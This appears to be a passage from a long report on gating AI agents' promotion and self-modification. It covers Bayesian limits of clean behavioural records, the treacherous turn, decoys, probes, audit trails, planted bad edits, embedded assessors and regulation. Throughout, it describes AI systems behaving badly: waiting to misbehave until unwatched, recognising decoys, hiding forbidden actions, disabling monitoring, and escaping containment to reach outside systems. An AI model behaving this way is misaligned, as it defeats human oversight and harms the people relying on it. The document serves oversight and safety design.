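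Højmark and colleagues looked for a similar flaw in checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 model. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these roles. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The two copies behaved much alike when made from checkpoints early in capability training, but with checkpoints from late in training, a copy's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

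An agent like the late checkpoint would be a poor candidate for the last promotion, which removes the reviewer. However, these checkpoints had not gone through safety training, so the problem may be smaller in released models. An agent that wants to please the grader is also fairly predictable. If staff keep checking a random sample of live tickets, and the agent can't tell which ones, it still has a reason to behave well.

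*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with the same alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand.

### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known reason to doubt that good conduct survives a growth in power in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He describes a misaligned agent, meaning one with aims its developers would reject. While the agent is weak, it behaves well, because misbehaving would get it corrected or shut down before it could achieve its aims. Once it is too strong to stop, it no longer needs to behave well and pursues those aims openly. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. In his story, researchers test a promising AI in a sandbox, get results as good as they could hope for, and let it out.

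Bostrom warns against reading the idea of a treacherous turn too narrowly. An agent might accept its own shutdown if it expected its developers to give the next version similar goals. It might even malfunction deliberately in a way that reassures the engineers, so that they trust their next design more. A treacherous turn can also happen without planning. An AI that aims to make its sponsor happy may be sincerely helpful until it becomes clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Similarly, a coding agent that aims to close tickets might fix bugs properly for months, then gain the right to delete accounts and discover that deleting a customer's account also closes that customer's tickets.

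Good conduct at an early stage can't rule out bad aims, but that doesn't mean a well-behaved agent is probably misaligned. A clean record is still evidence of alignment, though perhaps very weak evidence, because an aligned agent (one whose aims are what its developers intended) would nearly always have one, and a misaligned agent would have one at most as often. A clean record would be evidence of misalignment only if misaligned agents were more likely to have one, for example because they took more care than aligned ones to avoid small mistakes.

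*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls the underlying difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers need an AI to reject catastrophic options when they are real, but can't safely test this by offering it real ones. The coding company, for example, can't give its agent a chance to empty the payment system to find out whether it would.

### What twenty clean stages are worth

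Bayes' rule shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose an aligned agent always passes a stage and a misaligned one passes with probability s, independently each time. After n clean stages, the odds that the agent is aligned have grown by a factor of

(1 / s)ⁿ

Twenty clean stages favour the aligned hypothesis by about 87 to 1 if s is 0.8, but by only about 1.2 to 1 if s is 0.99. The table starts from a 10% chance that the agent is misaligned.

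| Chance that a misaligned agent passes each stage | Factor after 20 clean stages | Remaining chance that the agent is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 87 | 0.13% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 1.3% |
| 99% | 1.2 | 8.3% |
| 100% | 1 | 10% |

In practice the company doesn't know s. If it thinks a misaligned agent is equally likely to be the impulsive kind (80%) or the patient kind (99%), twenty clean stages favour alignment by 2.4 to 1. The impulsive kind is then almost ruled out, and patient agents make up nearly 99% of the remaining risk. If some misaligned agents would never misbehave at an early stage, more clean stages can't remove the risk they pose. A company that starts out thinking there is a 1% chance it has such an agent will still put the chance at about 1% after a thousand clean stages.

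The value of s depends on what the agent had a chance to do. The company would learn nothing about theft from a month of fixing typos, since an agent willing to steal would fix them too. A record is stronger evidence if the agent turned down opportunities that looked both valuable and unwatched. The company can create such opportunities as decoys, but their quality matters much more than their number. Suppose it plants 20 apparently unmonitored chances to copy customers' payment details, and a misaligned agent would take an unsuspected one 20% of the time. Refusing all 20 favors alignment by the full 87 to 1. But if a misaligned agent would recognize 90% of the decoys and never touch those, it would take each one only 2% of the time on average, and the same clean record favors alignment by only 1.5 to 1.

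### When rising stakes expose a bad partner

Economists have studied the same problem between people. Watson points out that countries rarely sign one huge arms treaty, because a country that complied would face disaster if the other cheated. Instead, they start with a few issues and add more. Starting small limits the damage from cheating, and may also lead a partner who never meant to cooperate for long to cheat early, while little is at stake. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, Watson shows that trustworthy partners can build a relationship this way however pessimistic they are about each other at first.

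A bad partner cheats early only if waiting doesn't pay. Suppose a misaligned agent can gain 5 by misbehaving now or 100 by misbehaving at the last stage, and each stage of delay takes 10% off the value of the prize. Waiting n stages is better when

100 × 0.9ⁿ > 5

which gives n < ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4. Waiting pays for up to 28 stages, far more than the coding company's four.

| Gain now | Later prize | Lost per stage of delay | Longest wait that pays |
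|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 10% | 28 stages |
| 5 | 100 | 50% | 4 stages |
| 5 | 100 | 1% | 298 stages |
| 50 | 100 | 10% | 6 stages |
| 5 | 10 | 10% | 6 stages |

The company can't set the agent's patience, but it can change the other numbers that determine how long waiting is worthwhile. Spending caps reduce what the agent could gain by misbehaving later, and good decoys raise the apparent gain from misbehaving now. Replacing the agent often would also help. If each stage carries a 10% chance that the company replaces it with a version that has different aims, the longest worthwhile wait drops from 28 stages to 14. Replacement doesn't help if the agent expects its successor to share its goals, as in Bostrom's case, and a self-modifying agent may have some influence over its successor's goals.

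How fast the stakes rise matters too. In the model of Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, a principal, such as a manager, sets the stakes in each period. The agent either cooperates, for a modest payment, or betrays the principal for a larger sum, which ends the relationship. Both amounts grow with the stakes. Suppose that at stakes a the payment is a and the gain from betrayal is 20a, that a′ is the next period's stakes, and that the agent again discounts by 10%. Betraying now beats waiting one period when

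20a > a + 0.9 × 20a′

so the stakes must rise by less than 5.6% per period, or the agent will do better to wait. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about 43 periods. The move from reviewed to unreviewed work is a much larger jump, and a bad agent would have every reason to wait for it.

Hua and Watson also show that the timing of betrayal depends heavily on what the two sides expect. In one set of examples, the principal starts with a 38% chance of facing a trustworthy agent. With the same payoffs, there is one equilibrium in which every bad agent betrays in the first period and another in which none betrays until the stakes reach their maximum in period 30. Neither is stable if the principal can change the plan. In the early-betrayal case, a principal who has seen one good period knows that the agent is trustworthy and wants to skip to the highest stakes. A bad agent that expected this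 would have behaved well in the first period.

A company with a promising agent will be tempted to speed up its schedule after a good first month. But a slow schedule exposes bad agents only if they expect the company to keep to it. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson studied people playing a two-round game and reached a similar view, that the best design makes the second round's stakes larger than the first's "but not too much larger".

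### Would a real agent wait?

The argument so far depends on a misaligned agent having great self-control. To have a 99% chance of completing a stage of 10,000 tasks without misbehaving, the agent can misbehave only about once in a million tasks. If only 20 of the 10,000 tasks offer it any gain from misbehaving, it can still act on only about one in 2,000 such opportunities. Most training rewards a model for finishing the task in front of it, and it isn't obvious why this would produce aims that span dozens of stages and several versions of the agent.

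Models have also tended to misbehave early and openly. They have cheated on tests, edited the tools that recorded their conduct and switched off monitoring during routine work. A model waiting for a later chance to scheme would not risk detection for so little. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judges most current models to be "pretty well aligned".

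The same essay nevertheless expresses strong concern about future models, with good reason. Visible misconduct is evidence that some models are impulsive, but nobody has counted the misconduct that went unnoticed. Developers train away the failures they find, which could leave the better-hidden ones. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have already tried to cover up forbidden actions. An agent can also pass a gate just by learning which actions get punished and when somebody is looking, without a thirty-stage plan. The o3 experiment suggests that ordinary capability training can teach something close to that.

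Patient scheming therefore seems less likely than carelessness in today's agents, but a clean record does little to lower the probability the company assigns to scheming.

### How far alignment training carries over

If training can give a model good dispositions that hold in unfamiliar situations, the company has a reason to trust the agent besides its record. Until recently there was little direct evidence on whether it can. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes two requirements, that good behaviour survive new tools and software around the model and that it survive new real-world situations. The paper cites an experiment in which standard training from human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not when it worked as an agent.

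The most detailed positive results come from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which used fictional dilemmas in which an AI can reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of runs. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

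Kutasov and colleagues then tried training examples much less like the test, using chats in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. These worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text, and they did better on a separate, broader audit. Training on near-copies of the test had lowered misconduct on the test but not on held-out audits. This is Goodhart's law applied to conduct, because a clean record at a gate is weak evidence of good conduct elsewhere if the developer trained the agent on similar cases. The reasoning in the examples seems to have mattered most. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's published principles, misconduct rose to 19%.

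Other groups report similar transfer. *SIGMA* (2026) trained models only on single-message dilemmas and reports that misconduct in longer agent tasks fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. They saw gains on dozens of benchmarks outside the training domains, and these persisted when testers pressured the models. AI agents can now find such methods themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known failures, such as deception. The agents' best fixes carried over to a held-out benchmark and to models up to 4.7 times as large, and outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers.

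Behavior in one setting can also clearly fail to predict behavior in another. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well and another on the same number about AIs that behaved badly. The models differed as expected on multiple-choice questions close to those documents. In most chat tests the difference disappeared, and in agent tasks neither model differed significantly from one trained on no such documents. Models trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, sometimes misbehave much more widely, but *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that this effect weakens as a request gets further from the training examples in the model's internal representation.

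Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". This fits the mixed results better than the claim that it always or never generalizes well. Training that explains reasons and covers varied situations can carry over surprisingly far, but a company can't assume that a particular model's training has. All of these studies used tests, and none gave a model real power that nobody could take back, which is the step that matters for the treacherous turn.

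Carlsmith proposes narrowing that gap with harmless versions of the same step. If developers can first make sure the AI isn't deliberately misleading them, they can study how its behaviour changes in similar transitions where misconduct can't succeed. The coding company could move the agent from reviewed to apparently unreviewed work in a sandbox, many times and in many forms, before doing so on live systems.

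### Whether dispositions survive self-modification

A good disposition also has to last through the agent's own edits, and small approved changes can gradually weaken it. Wang and colleagues warn that edits can also make the agent harder to correct while it keeps performing well. If corrections tend to lower its reward, an agent that optimises for reward has an incentive to give them less weight, even without hostility towards people.

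There is some evidence that good dispositions can survive further training. Kutasov and colleagues trained small Claude models on documents about Anthropic's principles and then put them through reinforcement learning. The benefit persisted and even grew, but the later training itself targeted harmlessness, which made this result more likely. An agent that edits itself to close tickets faster would not be training for harmlessness. In OpenAI's experiment, where the later training covered mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, the effects of the documents tended to disappear.

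*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes one possible reason. Some research finds that models resist later training and drift back towards tendencies from pretraining, the first and longest phase, in which they learn from huge amounts of text. If so, good tendencies acquired early may last, while those added at the end could wear off under self-training. This is another reason to repeat the full promotion test after an agent changes its weights. Wang and colleagues also propose reserving some of the agent's capacity for learning from corrections and keeping ordinary optimisation from using it up.

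### Evidence from inside the model

Looking inside the model could distinguish agents that behave identically. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment in Anthropic's tests. Judged by conduct alone, it would have looked perfect, but it misbehaved more once researchers suppressed its internal signs of suspicion.

Such evidence can be far more informative than additional clean stages. Suppose a probe of internal activity raises an alarm for 90% of patient misaligned agents and 10% of aligned ones. If it raises no alarm, the odds of alignment rise by a factor of 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. At a pass rate of 99%, the company would need about 219 clean stages to learn as much. After twenty clean stages, a probe result with no alarm would reduce the chance of misalignment from 8.3% to about 1%.

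It is hard to know whether the probe really catches 90%. Researchers usually test such methods on models they have deliberately made misaligned, and a naturally misaligned model may look different inside. Højmark and colleagues tested their measure of how closely a model follows its grader this way. On one coding-style test, the measure rose from 33 to 86 points for a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to exploit scoring, but much less for a second such model. Tools that describe internal activity in words have similar limits. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* recommends using them in pre-release audits to generate hypotheses, which auditors must then confirm by other means.

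Evidence from training can fill some of the gaps. Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing checkpoints during training, because a model that has learned to please its grader may behave the same as an aligned one while it is being graded. The company could ask its model supplier for these audits and for a list of the failures that training targeted, so that it knows which clean results to discount. None of this would expose an agent like Bostrom's sponsor-pleaser in advance, since it has no hidden plan until it discovers the new option. To guard against such an agent, the company has to limit what each new permission allows and repeat the internal checks after the agent has begun using it.

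## Who audits a gate and who may open it

Every gate depends on the people who run it, and some of them benefit when the agent passes. If the product team sets the pass mark, scores the test and approves the promotion, nobody else is in a position to notice if the team lowers the mark after a bad week.

### Four jobs for different people

| Job | What it involves | Who could do it for the coding agent | Risk if the product team does it |
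|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the criteria | Choosing measures, thresholds and the error budget | Safety staff, with advice from customers | The threshold drifts down to what the agent can reach |
| Running the tests | Freezing the version, drawing tasks, scoring them | A separate test team | The team repeats a failed test until it passes |
| Checking the process | Confirming that the testers followed the plan | An outside auditor | Nobody discovers the repeated tests |
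| Deciding | Opening the gate, refusing, or stopping the agent | A named executive outside the product team | The launch date outweighs the evidence |

A small company may not have enough people for four separate groups. It could let one team set the criteria and run the tests, as long as the team publishes the criteria before testing. Letting testers audit their own process is riskier, because a tester who quietly reran a failed test is unlikely to report it.

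AI companies do most of the auditing and gate-opening themselves. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, the top leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Outsiders mostly check the process. For example, METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether an attacker could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b to cross the company's danger thresholds. METR made 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and the advisory group. It could improve the test but had no say in what OpenAI decided based on the result. The review was deliberately narrow, and OpenAI had to approve METR's public account of it.

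### How drug trials keep results from the sponsor

A large drug trial usually has a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians with no financial stake in the drug. It works roughly like this:

1. Hospitals send their results to a data centre. In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor the sponsor's staff know who is getting the drug.
2. A statistician outside the sponsor's trial team splits the results by treatment and sends them only to the committee.
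3. The committee discusses recruitment and data quality with the sponsor, then meets alone to compare the treatments.
4. It advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial, normally without revealing any numbers.
5. The sponsor makes the final decision.

A trial of the weight-loss drug naltrexone-bupropion went wrong at the fourth step. When a quarter of the heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths needed for the final analysis had occurred, patients on the drug had a 41% lower rate than those on placebo. The drug's maker published this result in a patent. By the halfway point the difference had shrunk to 12%, which could easily have been chance. Nissen and colleagues reported in 2016 that the trial ended early because of the disclosure, so it never settled whether the drug was safe for the heart.

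A similar committee for the coding agent would receive the scores after each 400 reviewed tickets and tell the company only whether to continue, promote or stop. The company would have to send scores to the committee before anyone on the product team saw them. The company's reviewers see their own corrections, but if 40 reviewers handle 50 tickets each, none can tell a 4% correction rate from a 5% one. Committee members would need pay that doesn't depend on the outcome, and a written charter limiting what they may tell the company. A serious failure would have to stop the agent at once, without waiting for the committee.

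The secrecy would be weaker than in medicine, because an AI company can run its own agent on similar tickets and guess how the official test is going, while a drug company can't privately repeat its trial on other patients. The committee would still prevent the product team from ending the test when the results happen to look good.

### OpenAI's reviews, halts and pauses

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safeguards for three stages of a model's life. A model has to pass a safety review of both itself and its safeguards before moving to the next stage.

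| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A sealed-off environment without live internet access | Containment and monitoring |
| Staff use | The internet, company chat, source code and internal systems | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Individual users and organisations | Alignment, filters and later investigation of misuse |

The review before staff use may matter most for self-modification, because the model then leaves containment and gains access to the systems OpenAI uses to build its successors. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI first tests the model's alignment and how easily people and software can monitor it. For its most capable models, the company adds outside tests before public release.

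OpenAI tightened these rules after an incident in July 2026, when models escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some training of its next models. In a second escape on September 20, an agent meant to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the internet address filter and sent questions to a public chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that a monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the kill switch failed.

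OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It had said it would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and attacking the system again to look for other gaps, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself judged whether it had met them.

OpenAI can now halt a research job through a central system. Its *Control Room* reports that model output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops if the control system breaks down. If detection and human review took as long as they did in September, and the decision to stop were immediate, those 35 seconds would be about 3% of the time from the escape to the halt. Faster detection would therefore help more than a faster shutdown. OpenAI now also stops a job automatically, without waiting for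 a human decision, when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

### What a safety case adds

A safety case is useful because it states the assumptions on which a claim of safety depends. OpenAI's case for the September training run assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The first assumption was false but the second held, so the company knew which part of the argument to repair and had a record of monitoring working as a second layer of protection.

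OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misconduct. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because AI can develop new abilities that make it harder to analyse than an aircraft or a reactor.

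*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws on the long use of safety cases in safety-critical industries. That history includes failures. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) blamed, among other things, a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. A company could easily make the same assumption about an agent that has behaved well. Someone outside the team that writes the safety case should be assigned to try to refute it.

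### Thresholds for automated AI research

The largest AI companies have restrictive thresholds for models that can do AI research.

| Framework | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | As useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | A halt in development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
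| Google DeepMind, September 2025, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security and a safety case, including for large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, automation | AI can replace any Google team working on AI, at similar cost | Stricter security and a safety case |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | AI can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Stronger security and a written case that the risks of misaligned models are acceptably low |
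| Anthropic, July 2026 | The twofold speed-up in progress, plausibly because of AI | An account of the risk and the safeguards in regular risk reports |

Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below its main ones, which gives the company some time to prepare. When a model reaches an alert threshold, internal councils have to approve a response plan. None of the frameworks attaches a permitted error rate to these thresholds, so two careful people could disagree about whether a model has crossed one, especially where the wording is "substantially faster".

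### When the rules change as a model approaches them

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might release even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). It began another rewrite in August 2026, when its model Astra had just come close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met that threshold. OpenAI had a legitimate reason for the rewrite. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the old text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

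Anthropic has also changed its rules at awkward moments. In May 2025, it narrowed its stricter security standard to exclude some attacks by insiders, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model covered by that standard. In February 2026, it dropped a promise not to train a model without first guaranteeing that its safeguards were adequate, as Time reported in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). Anthropic told Axios in August that its commitment to scaling safely hadn't changed, and that its guardrails prevent misbehaviour that might require a pause.

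A company shouldn't have to keep a bad rule just because a model is close to failing it. But it can apply the new rule only from the next model onwards, and publish how the current model does under both rules. If the old rule is out of date, the company should easily be able to explain why the model fails it.

### Keeping a record that nobody can quietly rewrite

An auditor can't check a decision without knowing exactly what the company tested. For each decision at the coding agent's gate, the record should contain:

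- cryptographic fingerprints of the frozen agent, including its memory and permissions, and of the test material
- the criteria and the date when the company fixed them
- every attempt, including failed and interrupted ones
- the error budget before and after the test
- the decision, the name of the person who made it, and any objections

To make changes detectable, each entry also includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If somebody deletes a failed test from March, every later entry stops matching. The company could still rebuild the chain from March onwards, but an outside auditor would notice if the company sends it the latest fingerprint every evening.

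The chain shows only that nobody altered the entries later, not that they were true when written. The protected evaluator should therefore write them, rather than the agent or the product team. Ginns and colleagues propose something similar for automated AI research. A gateway made of ordinary software, with no AI model, would carry out and log each of the research model's actions, and a copy of the log would stay outside the company.

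The auditor should also repeat part of the test on fresh material. Suppose the coding agent passed with 80 corrections in 2,000 tickets, or 4%. The auditor draws 500 new tickets, expects about 20 corrections and finds 35. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred audits. The original test material may have leaked to the agent, the tickets may have become harder, or the testers may have left something out of the record. The auditor should decide before the retest how large a gap would suspend the promotion, for the same reason the company fixes its own criteria in advance.

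### Planting bad changes

An auditor can find out how many harmful edits the gate lets through by submitting edits known to be bad and counting how many the gate accepts. The auditor can't learn this from a complete record or a repeated test.

Suppose the coding agent proposes about 1,800 edits in a quarter. The auditor's engineers secretly add 100 bad ones of three kinds. Some break a common task, some slightly weaken a protected ability, and some are dangerous only in combination with an earlier edit. Over the same period, the gate rejects 150 of the agent's own edits that a later investigation confirms were harmful. If the gate misses real and planted edits of the same kind at the same rate, then for each kind

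real edits missed = real edits caught × (planted edits missed / planted edits caught)

| Kind of bad edit | Planted | Caught | Missed | Real ones caught | Estimated real ones missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a common task | 40 | 40 | 0 | 110 | 0 |
| Weakens a protected ability | 40 | 37 | 3 | 30 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous in combination | 20 | 11 | 9 | 10 | 8.2 |
| Total | 100 | 88 | 12 | 150 | About 11 |

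So about 11 harmful edits are probably in use, most of them dangerous in combination. The company should look for those first. Applying the overall miss rate of 12% to all the edits would have given about 20, because the planted edits included more of the difficult kinds than the agent's own edits.

The estimate is rough because catching all 40 of the simplest edits is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 7%, which would mean eight or nine more harmful edits in use. The estimate will also be too low if the edits the engineers invent are easier to spot than the agent's real mistakes. Re-creating faults that once got past the gate, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers, makes the planted edits more realistic.

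The trial must also be safe. If the gate accepts a planted edit, a hidden switch should stop it from reaching live systems. The agent must not store the edit in memory, because it might later copy the fault. The auditor also needs a reserved share of the error budget, so that planted edits don't use up the allowance for genuine ones. Planting a few edits known to be good would show whether the gate also blocks useful changes.

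### Assessors inside OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from four outside organisations would work inside the company.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that existing tests may have missed | One training run at first |
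| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Results mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Assessors who work inside the company can examine models long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks, such as a model tampering with its successor, can also arise while only the company's staff are using the model.

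The access falls short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat. If an OpenAI employee the company hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

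Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Disputes go to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the board's safety committee, which Transluce can also approach directly. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the staff. It may remove confidential information from the report, and Transluce may say whether the removals affected its conclusions.

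Apollo has similar rights. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the freedom to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Under further terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay is reasonable for a security hole, but less so for a finding that a model should not go into use next week.

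The terms that Transluce published give it no power to stop a training run or a release. It also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models that embedded assessors are best placed to examine. The board's safety committee will receive the full report and could act on the findings, but the assessors can't make it do so.

Good relations between assessors and staff also matter. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak, and urge the company to keep its promise of embedded auditors. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press. Whatever the reason for the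 dismissals, employees who don't know which conversations are allowed will probably have fewer of them.

Payment is another source of pressure. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*) compared factories that chose and paid their own pollution auditors with factories whose auditors were randomly assigned, paid from a central fund and randomly rechecked. Auditors under the usual system tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories polluted less. An AI industry fund could work the same way if there were enough qualified auditors to assign.

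### Proposals to give outsiders the power to block

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, proposes regulating the most powerful models somewhat like aircraft. Independent testers would examine every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The testers could be a public agency or government-licensed private organisations. A government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, subject to protections against political favouritism.

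That proposal concerns the use of finished models. Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), calling for a government power to block risky training, evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The wait would gate the step that closes a self-improvement loop.

A competent team could test a model properly in 60 to 90 days if it was ready on the first day, but probably not if it spent the first month negotiating access and hiring staff. METR's investigation of Anthropic took 11 weeks, though Apollo's team plans to spend four months at OpenAI. Fifteen people could do the 5,000 hours of checking for the coding agent's promotion test in 60 days.

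Members of the US Congress had put forward three major AI proposals by December 4, 2026, and none is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | A revised version of an earlier bill | No binding federal safety standards |
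| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before the release of an advanced model | A model could help build its successor before anyone seeks approval to release it |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended harm to third parties, and possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

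At the current pace, the time horizons of AI agents would grow about thirtyfold in those 18 months. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a gate on self-improvement, because it covers what happens inside the companies, but it could easily arrive too late for the models it is meant to control.

Ginns and colleagues would let any of several monitoring systems freeze an automated research run, but only a person on an outside review panel could release it, so the company could not decide to resume. One of the monitors would come from a rival AI company, because a monitor from the same developer might share the research model's blind spots. That seems the hardest part to arrange without a law, since the company would have to show a competitor its most valuable work.

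### Capture, delay and rivals who don't wait

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The fear is that large companies will write rules that only they can afford to follow. A high compute threshold spares small developers most of the cost, and letting companies choose among licensed testers makes it harder for one company to control all the testers. But testers chosen this way have a reason to be lenient.

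Regulators can also be captured when they depend on a company's expertise. US aviation regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes. AI regulators will be tempted to rely on company staff in the same way, because few people outside the companies understand the newest models. Assigning testers at random, paying them centrally and planting failures for them to find would all help, even if the regulator knows less than the company.

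Delay has drawbacks. If the coding agent was ready in May and the gate opens in August, customers wait three months longer for repairs. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, during which time horizons rise by about 7% at the current growth rate. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring also adds about 20% to computing costs. These drawbacks are small compared with another break-in at someone else's company. A 90-day wait is more serious, since time horizons grow by about 75% in that time.

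The hardest objection is that a careful company will lose its lead to one that doesn't wait. OpenAI's 2025 rule on critical-risk models had an escape clause, but if every company's rule has one, the least careful company sets the standard for all. Ginns and colleagues see no sign of an agreement among all the leading developers to stop. Shared rules with narrower aims may be easier to negotiate. OpenAI has proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and developers would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each one. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) says the exact threshold and the way to pass it are still undecided.

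A company without such an agreement can still do a lot. Audit records and planted failures barely slow it down. If it waits 75 days, it loses its lead only if a rival is less than 75 days behind and doesn't wait too. While it waits to use a model to build its successor, the company can still sell an earlier, tested one.

### Whether people can keep up

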